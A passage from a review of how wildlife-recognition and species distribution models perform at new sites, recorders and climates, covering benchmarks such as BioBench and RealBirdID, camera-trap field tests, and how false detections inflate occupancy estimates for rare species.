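- Political borders: regions with many photographs, such as California, against neighbours that may have far fewer.

For most of these comparisons, Sierra and colleagues trained a model on one part, A, and tested it on held-out photographs from A and from the other part, B. They then compared the change in accuracy with the difference in species frequencies between the two parts, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the parts share no species. They subtracted the small distance that appears even between training and test photographs from the same part. If accuracy changed by more than the remaining distance, they called the division strongly biased, because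 something beyond species frequencies must differ. If accuracy changed by less, they called the division weakly biased.

They found that the biases affected accuracy less than the shift in species frequencies would suggest. More training data helped, though how much depended on the bias. This is mildly reassuring for developers who have only volunteers' photographs, but the measure is rather arbitrary. Suppose two species each make up half of part A, while one of them makes up 90% of part B. The distance between the two sets of frequencies is about 0.38. A model could lose 30 percentage points of accuracy between the two parts, which most users would consider a disaster, and the division would still count as weakly biased.

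Sierra and colleagues also trained a model on B and compared the two models on B's test photographs. If the model from A does better, A's photographs were better training data for B than B's own. This comparison is more useful to a park with few photographs that has to choose between training a model on them and using one from a neighbour with many.

### Choosing a model by its score on web photographs

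Developers of a new recogniser usually start from an existing vision model, often chosen for its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested whether this way of choosing works for ecology, using 46 pretrained models and nine tasks. The tasks contained 3.1 million images in total, including camera-trap photographs, drone video, pressed plants and plankton. Stevens left each model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output.

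ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the ecological scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.55. Among models with more than 75% accuracy on ImageNet, it fell to 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.65. Stevens concludes that, for two such models, the one with the better ImageNet score is the worse one for ecology about 30% of the time. (The formula behind this figure is exact only for another measure of rank agreement, so the 30% is approximate.)

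Two general-purpose models, DINOv2 and AIMv2, both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but their macro F1 scores on iWildCam were 30.5 and 20.5. BioCLIP 2 scored only 24.7 on iWildCam, even though it was trained on pictures of organisms and was the best of the leading models at identifying plants and fungi.

ImageNet accuracy still has some value for choosing a model. SigLIP 2 had the highest ImageNet accuracy among the best models of each family and the highest average over the nine tasks. A developer who picked it would have done well overall and only slightly worse than the best model on camera traps. Stevens also points out that testing models without further training on the task underestimates what they could achieve with it, and such training could change the ranking.

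### Are benchmark scores misleading?

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) take a much harsher view of benchmarks in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion piece that reports no experiments of its own. They argue that in camera-trap images, distance, angle, background and other species can combine in so many ways that no test set can match the data a model is used on. They conclude that most, and perhaps all, current measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses.

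Their main ecological example is a 2020 study by Tabak and colleagues, who trained a network on over 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on data like its training data but as little as 36% on other datasets from the same region. They also cite a study of bird flocks in which the models with the best machine-vision scores for estimating the birds' posture did not give the most accurate results when people checked them.

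The 36% is the worst of several results, so it shows how large a loss can be, not how large it usually is. The argument is strongest against scores from familiar sites. Beery and colleagues showed that a test on held-out cameras reveals much of the loss, but one set of new cameras may not resemble the next. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want journals to require links to online tools that let users test a model on their own labelled images. A park could then at least get a score for its own cameras.

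In *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, the University of Exeter's press release about the article, Murray warns that a wildlife model can work badly yet seem "very confident in its conclusions". This is a remark, not a measurement, but Beery and colleagues give two examples. At new cameras, their classifier labelled a bobcat as a domestic cat in three successive images, with an average confidence of 0.82, and another bobcat as a raccoon, with 0.84. A project that accepted every label above 0.8 would probably have recorded both mistakes. Beery and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how common confident errors are.

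### Sound recorders

Koh and colleagues point out that sound recorders pose the same problem as cameras. Each fixed recorder picks up its own mix of species and background noise, so a recogniser that works at one recorder may fail at another.

Training recordings can also differ from field recordings in how they were made. In a focal recording, someone points a microphone at one animal, usually close and loud. A recorder left in a forest picks up distant and overlapping calls, wind, rain and long stretches without the target species. Researchers would therefore learn little about false alarms from a test made up only of focal recordings. For example, a recorder that runs all day produces 17,280 five-second clips. If the recogniser wrongly reports a certain owl in 1% of them, it will make about 170 false reports a day in a forest without that owl. To measure the false-alarm rate, researchers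 have to label stretches of continuous recording, including those in which nothing calls. They can't use the camera-trap figures instead, because forest noise and photo backgrounds may not affect accuracy equally.

### When the right answer is no answer

Some photographs do not contain enough information to identify the species, however good the model is. Certain birds look so alike that people need to hear them to tell them apart. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect such photographs. It uses 3,253 iNaturalist photographs that volunteers had identified only to genus, the group above species, and for which they had given a reason, such as poor image quality, a hidden feature or a missing call. An expert checked part of this set. For comparison, the study also includes 31,885 identifiable photographs of birds from the same genera, covering 3,442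 species.

The test included multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text. On the identifiable birds, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right species 12.7% of the time and GPT-5 10.4%. BioCLIP, an older and much smaller model trained on pictures of organisms, reached 17.0%. Both language models date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

Lawrence and colleagues also checked whether the models' confidence separated identifiable photographs from unidentifiable ones. For each possible confidence threshold, they calculated the share of unidentifiable photographs a model would decline to name and the share of identifiable ones it would decline by mistake. They summarised the results as a score, where 100 is perfect separation and about 50 is guessing. The models scored between 39.2 and 53.2, so no confidence threshold would reliably pick out the photographs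 that need a person to check them. Models that were better at naming birds were not reliably better at abstaining.

How often the language models abstained in their written answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked simply for the species, they rarely declined to answer. Over 15 versions of the same instruction, the abstention rate of one open model, InternVL3, typically varied between 3% and 23%. Telling another, Qwen2.5-VL, to refuse if unsure raised its average rate from 15% to 67%, while Gemma 3 almost never abstained whatever the instruction. The explanations for abstaining were also unreliable, because they usually cited image quality and almost never mentioned the need to hear the bird.

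Range maps, which limit the candidates to species likely at the location, greatly improved identification in all models. They did little to help models abstain when a photograph did not show enough to identify the species, and the language models became worse at abstaining. A wildlife project could add location data, see its accuracy rise, and still get species names for such photographs. A broader label would often be better, since GPT-5 gave the right genus for 59% of these photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 60%.

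### Costs and slow change

Nobody acted on a model's output in any of these experiments. They measure drops in accuracy, and the scores treat all mistakes of one kind alike, whatever their consequences would be in the field. Suppose a village that wants an elephant alarm can choose between two recognisers, one with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.69, the other with a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.95. Both have an F1 of about 0.80, so they would rank equally on a benchmark that uses F1, but the difference between them would matter to the villagers. Over 100 visits by elephants, the first would miss 5 and raise about 43 false alarms, while the second would miss 31 and raise about 4.

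Some choices that make the tests cleaner also make them easier than working in the field. Koh and colleagues removed test images of species that were absent from the training set, so their scores exclude the errors a model would make on a newly arrived species. Like Beery and colleagues, they also used labelled images from additional unseen cameras to decide which version of a model to keep. A park that has just put up its first cameras has no such images.

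The camera-trap tests also leave out gradual change at a site. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days to remove it, and Koh and colleagues assigned dates at random when they built the test set for familiar cameras. To test for gradual change, researchers would train a model on early years and score it on later ones. *WILDS* includes such a test, in which models identify the use of land or buildings in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. In the region with the lowest score, accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% when the training data also included images from the later period.

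## Field tests of species recognition at new sites

People who prepare benchmark images label them, discard the awkward ones and often make sure that every test species also appears in the training data. A wildlife project has its own cameras, placed where the terrain allowed, and usually uses a model that someone else trained. In *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, Alsini (2026) reviewed 201 camera-trap studies to find out how well species-recognition models work under these conditions.

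In August 2026, Alsini searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from 2020 onwards that applied software to images of free-ranging animals from unattended cameras. The search returned 637 records, of which Alsini read 231 in full and kept 201. The review leaves out articles not in English and conference papers, where much of the newest computer-vision work appears. After AI software had sorted the records, Alsini made all the decisions alone. Alsini rechecked 41 of them and reached the same decision each time, but people can easily repeat a mistake when they recheck their own judgements, and Alsini accepts that two independent reviewers would have been better. The review's percentages may be slightly off.

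Of the 201 studies, 124 (62%) tested a model on something other than a random sample of its own training material. That share has varied between 51% and 80% since 2020 without a trend. Of the 124, 61 held out whole sites, 39 used a different dataset, 15 used a later period and nine used other cameras at the same site. A further 61 studies used only a random split, on which a model can score well by memorising the scenery, and 16 reported no measured test of either kind. Only 70 studies (35%) reported a field trial or a working deployment, and 28 of these included no test beyond the training data.

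In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) published a British detector for 28 common mammals and birds with a mean average precision of 0.984. They state clearly that the test images came from the same sites and cameras as the training images, and they leave new sites to future work. Evaluations of an earlier model from the same project found good precision for foxes and hedgehogs, but recall was a problem until the model had further training. New users can therefore infer little from the 0.984 score about how many animals the detector will miss.

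Alsini reports losses of between six and nearly seventy points out of 100 on new material. The smallest loss was for a version of SpeciesNet that researchers had adapted to 15 species of the Australian Wet Tropics. Its macro F1 fell from 96.4 to 90.9 in areas whose cameras had not been used for training. The largest was for a model that combines images with text, which correctly identified 84.8% of African images and 16.2% of American ones.

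This range comes from six cases that Alsini chose for a chart, each scored on its own measure, so it is not an estimate of the typical loss. The review's tables include both larger and smaller losses. An insect detector lost just over 70 points when researchers tested it in their own grassland plots and removed near-duplicate images, while a bat recogniser lost only one to three points at some new sites. One of the six comparisons, from the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone, also uses a different measure for each of its two figures. The first, 81%, is the share of single images that the model classified correctly. The second, 51%, is the share of whole events at new cameras for which it got both the species and the number of animals right, which would be harder at any site.

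### Why some models fail and others hold up

In one of the worst cases, researchers trained a recogniser at a single location in a temperate forest, then used it on a semi-arid heathland with the same design of camera. Its accuracy fell from 0.96 in the forest to 0.47 on the heathland. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing, was −0.01 on the heathland. The model's recall for birds was 0%, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the heathland had no birds.

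MegaDetector reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98 at the same heathland sites, so the images were not simply too difficult. Its task is easier, because it only detects animals, people and vehicles and doesn't name the species. But its developers also trained it on millions of images from many ecosystems, so no single background could have been a reliable clue. Alsini finds this breadth of training in the models that transfer well.

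Architecture seems to matter less. When researchers trained six kinds of network on images from Ohio and tested them on images from the American Southwest, the best lost 27 points and the others lost between 29 and 33.

Another study separated the effect of a new camera from that of a new habitat, using a survey whose sites differed in how much people had disturbed the land. With whole images, the classifier had an F1 of 0.47 overall. Its average F1 was 0.32 at new cameras where the level of disturbance was familiar, and 0.27 where that was new too. Most of the loss therefore came with the new camera. Cropping the images to the animal raised F1 under unseen conditions to 0.73, close to the 0.77 that cropped images gave overall. But cropping does not reliably solve the problem. In Beery and colleagues' test, the classifier was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new camera as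 at a familiar one when the images were cropped.

#### Where the camera stands

The accuracy of BatNet, a system for identifying bats at the sites where they hibernate, can depend heavily on the camera's position. BatNet finds the bat in an image, outlines it and then names the species. At the training sites, it named 99.3% of bats correctly, across 13 species. Its developers then tested it at six sites not used in training. Accuracy was between 96.7% and 98.2% where the camera was less than 3 metres from the bats and at an angle below 45 degrees, as in training. With other placements, accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 90.8%.

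The system failed mostly at detecting the bats. At the worst site, the detection step had an F1 of only 0.38. When the developers retrained that step alone, with 500 labelled examples from the new sites, accuracy rose to at least 95.5% at all six. The species classifier was unchanged, so it must already have been able to identify most of the bats once it had a proper image of them. This is fairly hopeful for people installing cameras, because they can measure distance and angle during installation.

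Image quality may also affect performance at new sites. A European recogniser for 88 kinds of mammal and bird had a mean average precision of 97.9% on its validation data, 90.4% in a German forest and 82.8% in a Polish one. Its developers attributed the larger drop in Poland to poorer images and lower camera angles. Both forests were new to the model, so testing in only one of them would have given a different estimate of its performance at new sites.

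Wind can be enough to make a model fail at a new site. In a test on three continents, software that only decides whether a series of images contains an animal was right for 77% to 96% of series at most of the cameras it had not been trained on, but for 42% at one camera exposed to wind, where the vegetation presumably moved a lot.

#### What the animal looks like in the frame

MegaDetector works well on most land mammals. Without any local training, it correctly classified 96.0% of animal images in a set of more than 350,000 images from 159 cameras in three Bavarian regions. Its daily counts had a correlation of 0.996 with manual ones. In *An Ecologist-Friendly R Workflow for Expediting Species-Level Classification of Camera Trap Images*, Petroni, Natucci and Massolo (2024) ran it on 21,861 photographs whose subjects people had already tagged. It found a subject in 93.1% of them and missed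 about 1,500. The Bavarian averages also hide weak sites. In one region, accuracy for people ranged from 52% to 97.9% between cameras, and the low end would matter to a park that wants to detect intruders.

A test in Arctic tundra helps explain where MegaDetector fails. Researchers compared motion-triggered images with time-lapse images, which a camera takes at fixed intervals. MegaDetector labelled about 95% of the motion-triggered images correctly, but only 56% to 62% of the time-lapse images. An animal has to come fairly close to set off a motion trigger, so it usually fills a good part of the frame. In a time-lapse image, it can be anywhere in view. The smallest animal MegaDetector found measured 60 pixels and the most distant was 222 metres away, whereas human reviewers found animals as small as 4 pixels and as far away as 2,551 metres. This explanation depends on the trigger and hardly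 at all on the landscape, because the change of trigger altered how large animals appeared in the images and MegaDetector had been trained mainly on animals that appeared large.

A project at two freshwater lakes used time-lapse cameras because birds on a lake are small, distant and impossible to record with motion triggers. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, MegaDetector's recall was 54.6%, and 2.5% of its detections were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced recall to 8.9%. The researchers stopped using the detector and checked all the images themselves.

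Zhang, Yao and colleagues note in *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* (2026) that users of MegaDetector often struggle to choose a threshold, and neither setting was usable on the lakes. Yet 0.8 is an ordinary choice. In *A Machine Learning Application to Camera-Traps* (2026), Villalva and Jordano used it to study how animals interact with plants, treating every image without a detection above 0.8 as blank. They knew that MegaDetector has trouble with small or partly hidden animals, so they also checked a random subset by hand. Without that check, they could not have known whether a plant had few animal visitors or MegaDetector had missed them.

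In the Everglades, researchers tested the detector on about 1.47 million time-lapse images from a snake survey. It removed 94.5% of the blank images but found only 17.1% of the images that contained a snake, compared with 96.2% for manual review. A project that measured only the hours saved might have judged it a success. The detector did much better on snakes longer than about 66 centimetres. When the researchers grouped images into detections, MegaDetector matched manual review for the large species and missed most of the small ones. Its training data had contained few snake images, and further training on the survey's images increased false positives about tenfold.

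Detectors can also miss fast-moving animals. *Habitat sharing and interspecies interactions in caves used by bats* describes a survey of caves in the Republic of Congo, where the team compared MegaDetector with manual review over the first six months. MegaDetector falsely reported animals or people in only 2.3% of photographs and found everything except insects and fast-moving bats. The team then used it for the remaining 13 months. That seems reasonable for studying which animals visit the caves, but it would have been a poor way to count the bats. DeepForestVision, a recogniser for African rainforests, works with several camera protocols, but it can also miss small, fast animals at night, according to The Applied Ecologist's *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests* (2026).

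A classifier's accuracy at a new site can depend more on training with similar animals than with similar backgrounds. On the tropical island of Guam, researchers tested a video classifier from a temperate region that had been trained on roe deer and wild boar. It correctly classified 78% to 84% of the videos of local deer and pigs. An African model, trained on tropical backgrounds but less similar animals, correctly classified 39% to 67% of the same videos, so choosing a model by climate or vegetation would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

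A site can also come to differ from the training data while its cameras stay in place. At watering points in Texas, a classifier trained on daytime images from 2017 found 87% of animals and falsely reported an animal in 4% of empty images. On images from the same sites in 2019, it found 81% of animals and the false-alarm rate was 22%. Testing the classifier only in the project's first year would have missed this increase in errors.

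### Collapse or good transfer?

Alsini describes published results on new sites as in open conflict. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, who wrote of a transferability crisis, relied on an American model whose accuracy fell to 36% on one outside dataset. Fergus and colleagues cite a much higher accuracy from the group behind that model, 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species. They also cite a Central African classifier that correctly labeled 90% of 23,868 images from 227 camera stations not used in its training.

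The results make more sense when the models are grouped by training data. Those whose performance dropped most had mostly been trained on images from one location or one continent. Those that continued to perform well had been trained on images from many places, such as a 26-class European recogniser built by several partners, which was right for 93.6% of more than 213,000 images from new sites. Broad training is not always enough. MegaDetector has some of the broadest training of any model in this field, but it failed on lake birds because small, distant animals were rare in its training images, wherever they came from. For the 15 Wet Tropics species, the original SpeciesNet had a macro F1 of only 13.3 before anyone adapted it. That comparison is unfair because SpeciesNet was tested with its full global list of species, while its rivals were limited to 15. But a local user who downloads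 the global version has the same problem unless a geographic filter shortens the list. Fergus and colleagues have the same concern about Britain, where a global model could misidentify an animal as any of hundreds of foreign species.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from averaging across species. The European recogniser was right for 93.6% of images overall, but it missed a third of the squirrels, and only 69% of its wolf reports and 45% of its ibex reports were correct. Someone surveying mammals in general could call this good transfer, even though nearly one in three wolf reports would mislead someone deciding where wolves live.

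O'Shea-Wheller and Murray are right that a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the next. But "crisis" is too strong a word for common, medium-sized mammals at ordinary camera distances, because broadly trained models have now passed several large tests on them. It is more accurate for small, rare or oddly photographed animals.

### From wrong labels to wrong occupancy

Agencies usually combine images into estimates before acting on them. The most common estimate is occupancy, the share of sites where a species is present. A camera can fail to record a species that lives at its site, so ecologists divide the survey into periods, such as weeks, and use the pattern of records across periods to correct for missed detections.

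In the simplest version, a species that is present at a site has the same chance p of being recorded each week. Over K weeks, the chance of at least one record is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

The occupancy estimate is the share of sites with any record, divided by the chance that an occupied site has at least one. Suppose a species lives at 30 of 100 sites, the survey lasts eight weeks and p is 0.30. That chance is then 0.94, so about 28 sites will have a record, and the estimate is 0.28/0.94, or about 0.30, which matches the true occupancy.

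Suppose that a recogniser misses a third of the weekly records, so that p falls to 0.20. Only about 25 sites will have a record, but the records at those sites will also be sparser. The model therefore estimates p as 0.20 and the chance of at least one record at an occupied site as 0.83, which again gives an occupancy estimate of 0.30. Missed animals make the estimate less certain but not necessarily wrong, so a project can sometimes tolerate mediocre recall, but only if the misses are spread fairly evenly across sites. If the recogniser misses every animal at certain sites, because of a steep camera angle for example, those sites have no records and the model counts them as mostly empty.

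False records are harder to handle because the standard model assumes there are none, so a single wrong label can make it treat an empty site as occupied. Suppose the same 100 cameras, with p at 0.30, each produce a false record of the species in 1% of weeks. A camera that takes 500 images a week reaches that rate with just one false label per 50,000 images. The table gives approximate expected results for three invented species.

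| Sites where the species lives | Empty sites with a false record | Estimated occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 3 | 64% |
| 30 of 100 | 5 | 37% |
| 10 of 100 | 7 | 20% |

The estimate for the common species is close enough for most purposes, but the estimate for the rare one is twice the true value. A rare species leaves more empty sites where false records can appear, and fewer real records to outweigh them. The correction for missed detections increases the error. In the last row, about 16 sites have a record, true or false. Most false records occur only once at a site, which makes the species look hard to detect, so the model raises its estimate from 16% to 20%. If the species disappeared, the remaining false records would look like those of an animal that lives at every site but is hardly ever detected.

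### Two tests that seem to contradict each other

Daniel Thornton of Washington State University led a study with Google in which MegaDetector and SpeciesNet entirely replaced people in labeling camera images. The 1,227 cameras, in Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, had taken about 3.8 million images. The team fitted occupancy models to the software's labels and to expert labels of the same images, and compared the results.

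For the 16 to 19 species compared in each region, occupancy differed by an average of 0.03 to 0.07. The direction of environmental effects, such as whether a species is more common at higher elevation, agreed in 83% to 94% of cases. The team's summary in The Applied Ecologist, *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), calls the two sets of models "remarkably similar" for most mammals. Washington State Magazine's *Quick, Spot the Animals* (2026) explains that repeated observations over time compensate for many individual mistakes. The software took days, whereas students and a supervisor had typically needed six or seven months.

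Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring*, reported much less encouraging results from the deserts of the western United States. They studied three animals that are easy to tell apart by eye: the black-tailed jackrabbit, the kit fox and the pronghorn. They labelled the images in seven ways, ranging from two people reviewing every image to a recogniser working alone, and treated the double human review as the truth. They tested the recogniser as downloaded and after further training on images from the region, and tried each version with and without discarding labels below 95% confidence.

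According to Alsini, the automated versions classified between 82% and 96% of the 388,108 images correctly, but the occupancy estimates had errors from −33% to +166%. If the true occupancy were 30%, such errors would give estimates between 20% and 80%. The models also got environmental effects wrong, so protection based on their maps could have gone to the wrong kind of habitat. Lonsinger and colleagues found that the 95% threshold did not consistently help, which fits the confident mistakes Beery and colleagues had seen at new cameras.

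The results contradict each other partly because the three-region figures are absolute differences averaged over species, while the desert figures are the extremes of relative errors. A difference of 0.05 is 8% of an occupancy of 0.60 but 100% of an occupancy of 0.05. The three-region average could therefore include some species with relative errors as large as those in the desert.

The two studies also used different recognisers. The desert team started from MLWIC2, an older American model, and false-positive rates in the automated versions ranged from 10% to 88%. Thornton's team found that their occupancy models could tolerate rates up to about 20%, and most of the desert results may lie beyond that limit. SpeciesNet's training set is so large that it may include images from some of the same regions, which would make the three-region test easier than a move to a new place. Dan Morris, who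 co-wrote the three-region study, also helped create SpeciesNet, so an independent repeat in a desert or a poorly studied forest would be a useful check.

The 20% limit should not become a rule. In the invented example above, just under a quarter of the rare species' weekly records are false, barely over the limit, yet the estimate is already twice the true value. The effect of false labels depends on where they fall. If the recogniser mistakes a deer for an elk at a site where elk live anyway, estimated occupancy hardly changes, but the same mistake at a site without elk makes the site count as occupied.

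Other tests have mostly been favourable. *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference about predator-prey co-occurrence* reports that true and automated labels led to similar conclusions about where predators and prey occur together, even though the classifier was only average. At the 227 Central African stations, occupancy estimates from automated labels agreed with those from expert labels for three of the four species tested. For the fourth, the endangered chimpanzee, the two sets of estimates were uncorrelated.

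### Rare species and their look-alikes

In the three-region study, too, the estimates diverged mainly for rare species and for those that resemble others. Estimates for rare species diverge partly because these species have few training images, so the recogniser learns them less well. They are also heavily outnumbered in the field, which cut the precision for the rare cat to 0.31. And in an occupancy model, they have the most unoccupied sites that false records can make appear occupied.

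A common look-alike species makes all of this worse because the false detections occur where the look-alike lives. Suppose coyotes live at 80 of 100 sites and wolves at 10, and a recogniser labels one coyote image in 200 as a wolf. A site with 400 coyote images over the season will have about two false wolf detections. Nearly every coyote site will look like a wolf site, so the estimated occupancy of wolves will be several times too high. The wolf map will also reflect coyote habitat, so if coyotes do well near farms, wolves will appear to do well there too. Longer surveys make this worse, since each extra month adds coyote images and therefore more false wolf detections.

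Random mistakes, such as labeling a moving branch as a wolf, have no reason to recur at the same site, and a manager may be suspicious of a single isolated record. But where coyotes are common, the software can repeatedly mislabel them as wolves. These reports look the same as those from a site with a resident wolf pack, and they count as strong evidence of wolves in the occupancy model, so someone has to look at the images to tell the two apart.

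People need not look at every image. Lonsinger and colleagues obtained reliable estimates when the software only removed empty images and one person identified the animals in the rest, which still saved 97.7% of the effort. This works only if the detector finds the animals being studied. It would discard most images of small snakes or lake birds before anyone saw them.

### How an inflated estimate could weaken protection

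Suppose an agency gives a wild cat extra protection, such as stopping logging near occupied sites or paying for more patrols, whenever its occupancy falls below 15%. In the invented survey above, the cat occupies 10 of 100 sites, but its estimated occupancy is 20%, so the protection never starts. The cat is then overexposed to risk in the sense used here, because the agency believes it is twice as widespread as it really is.

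False records also distort trends. If the cat declines from 30 sites to 10, it loses two thirds of its range, but the estimates fall from 37% to 20%, a loss of slightly under half. Constant false records keep the estimate above zero and make up more of it as the species nears disappearance. If the recogniser's false-alarm rate rises over the same years, as it did at the Texas watering points, the growing number of false records could hide the decline completely.

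An estimate that is too low may only lead an agency to overspend on a species that is doing well. But if the recogniser misses a species at a particular site, as the forest-trained model missed the heathland's birds, a planner may approve a road or mine there because the survey found no species of concern.

These are possible consequences, but the occupancy studies did not track whether any estimate affected a decision. Lonsinger and colleagues documented wrong estimates and wrong conclusions about habitat, which are more serious than a drop in accuracy, but they did not document a wrong decision or harm to an animal. Researchers can seldom study the link between a model's errors and such outcomes. Of the 201 studies in Alsini's review, 91 used a model's output in an ecological analysis and only 26 connected it to a management or conservation decision.

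## Tests of species distribution models in new places and climates

Species distribution models make predictions for places that nobody has surveyed, and sometimes for future climates. Planners need these predictions most where they have no records, so they can seldom check them there. Researchers can instead test a model by fitting it without records from distant places or later years, then measuring how well it predicts those records.

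### Fitting a model and scoring its map

The developer fits the model's response curves to data from survey sites with and without the species. Each curve relates one condition, such as temperature or rainfall, to the chance of finding the species. The developer then uses the curves to calculate how suitable each map square is.

Most of the tests below use a measure called AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen site where the species occurs than to a randomly chosen site where it does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A model with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank sites the wrong way round.

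AUC measures only how well a model ranks sites, but a planner has to choose a threshold that separates suitable sites from unsuitable ones. *Are Regional Habitat Models Useful at a Local-Scale?* tested regional maps for bats in south-eastern Australia against local data. The maps had fair to good AUC, but when a threshold was used to convert their scores to presence or absence, they did poorly for two species, with both false presences and false absences. The study warns against using such maps to allocate land for development or conservation without testing them first.

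### How a well-fitted curve goes wrong

A model can only learn the part of a response curve that its records cover. Suppose a survey covers sites between 8°C and 14°C and finds a certain lizard more often at the warmer ones. Two models fit the records about equally well. Writing t for the number of degrees above 8°C, each calculates a score s and converts it into a chance of presence, 1/(1 + e^−s):

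rising curve: s = −2.8 + 0.4t

humped curve: s = −3 + 0.7t − 0.05t²

| Temperature | Rising curve | Humped curve | Humped curve, held flat above 14°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 11°C | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| 14°C | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 18°C | 77% | 27% | 35% |
| 22°C | 94% | 5% | 35% |

Within the surveyed range, the two curves never differ by more than 5 percentage points, and a survey of a few hundred sites usually couldn't distinguish them. The humped curve peaks at 15°C, just above the temperature of the warmest site, so the records don't show the decline. At 22°C, the humped curve predicts the lizard almost nowhere, while the other predicts it almost everywhere.

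The last column shows what happens when software holds the curve flat beyond the last record, as some machine-learning models do. *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space* (Charney and colleagues, 2021) cites a review which found that this approach tends to overestimate the range of conditions a species can tolerate.

A model can also fail when every variable stays within its training range, because familiar values can occur in new combinations. Suppose all the warm sites in the surveyed region are wet, all the cool sites are dry, and a salamander lives only at the warm, wet sites. Models based on temperature, rainfall or a mixture of the two would fit the records equally well. In a new region that is warm and dry, a model based on temperature would predict salamanders everywhere, while one based on rainfall would predict none. Checking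 each variable separately would show nothing unusual about the region. Charney and colleagues cite a study of mammals in North America and Australia in which models transferred poorly between regions that differed in both their conditions and the correlations between variables.

In both examples, a developer who knew the true response curves could still draw a correct map. After a concept shift, such as when the hawk in the earlier example starts nesting in towns, knowing the old curves is not enough, and collecting more records from before the change would not help. A species may occupy different conditions because a competitor has disappeared, its population has shrunk or its migration has changed.

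### Sardines and anchovies in a marine heatwave

From 2014 to 2016, a marine heatwave made parts of the California Current, off the west coast of North America, up to 6°C warmer than usual. Muhling and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability of Species Distributions Deteriorates Under Novel Environmental Conditions*, used the heatwave to test models of Pacific sardine and northern anchovy, with separate models for adults and larvae. They trained the models on a random half of the survey data from 2003 to 2013, then tested them on the other half and on data from 2014 to 2018. They compared five modeling methods, ranging from a simple curve for sea surface temperature to random forests and neural networks.

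On the withheld half of the earlier data, AUC was above 0.7 for adults and larvae of both species. On the later data it fell to about 0.5 for adult sardine, so those maps were no better than guessing. It also fell markedly for larval sardine and adult anchovy.

Only the models of larval anchovy kept reasonable skill, mainly because their inputs included latitude, longitude and month. Anchovy kept spawning in the same two areas despite the warmer water, so a model that had learned those locations still worked. Although learning locations makes recognisers fail at new cameras, it was the more reliable approach here. Muhling and colleagues doubt that it would stay reliable through decades of warming.

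To check whether the models would have failed on any years outside their training data, the team trained new models on data from 2008 to 2018, including the heatwave, and tested them on 2003 to 2007, when temperatures were near average. The new models generally did better and predicted larval sardine well, so most of the original loss of skill probably came from the unusual conditions. The adult anchovy models, however, lost a lot of skill in this test too, partly because the fish had been rarer in the earlier years.

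The models failed only partly because the water was warmer than in the training data. Before the heatwave, the surveys had caught sardines mostly between about 10°C and 18°C, and all five methods predicted that they were unlikely to occur in warmer water. During the heatwave, trawls in the south often caught them above 19°C. Some of these fish may have belonged to a southern stock that had moved north. But the team also refitted and retested the models using only observations below 16.7°C, the usual dividing line between the two stocks. AUC for the later years was still below 0.6, so the relation between sardines and their environment had changed even at familiar temperatures.

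Training on a longer history did not help either. Records of larvae go back further than the trawl surveys, so the team extended the training data for larvae back to 1980. This added several strong El Niño events with very warm water, but skill in 2014–2018 fell slightly.

The simple temperature model was often among the weakest on the earlier data, but it was among the best on the later data for three of the four groups. A developer who chose a method by its score on the earlier years could easily have rejected the temperature model. The neural networks had one hidden layer of at most ten units, so the study is weak evidence about the much larger networks developers can now train.

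The sardine models correctly predicted that the fish would move north in spring but underestimated how far. An agency could still have used the failed maps to decide where to extend its surveys, though not to draw the boundary of a closed area. Part of the drop in AUC may be due to a change in the surveys, which covered less empty water in the later years. When the team added artificial absences at places no longer surveyed, AUC rose somewhat, but the general pattern of losses remained. The team also mentions a similar study in which models of marine mammals did better during the same heatwave.

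Researchers can't yet check projections for 2100 against observations, but they can test models in a simulated ocean where they know where every species lives. *Recommendations for quantifying and reducing uncertainty in climate projections of species distributions* describes one such test, in which models trained on conditions from 1985 to 2010 became steadily less accurate over the projection period. By 2100, an average of 21% of the area had conditions absent from the training data. The share was 28% for a simulated highly migratory fish and only 4% for a simulated groundfish, yet the groundfish model lost more predictive skill than the migratory fish model. The researchers attribute this to population dynamics that the distribution models did not include. A map can therefore become unreliable even if nearly all of the area it covers has conditions found in the training data.

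### Trees in the opposite corner of their range

Charney and colleagues tested how well models predict in new places, using presence and absence records from 286,551 forest plots across the western United States. They studied the 108 tree species with more than 120 records each. For each species, they divided the region into quarters at the median latitude and longitude of its records, then fitted a model in one quarter and used it to predict the opposite one, such as from the north-east to the south-west. They repeated this for all four quarters with ten algorithms and a combined prediction, using only climate variables.

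Every algorithm had an average AUC above 0.7 on withheld plots in the quarter used for training. The table shows the share of predictions for the opposite quarter that were better than guessing, which Charney and colleagues report for some of the algorithms.

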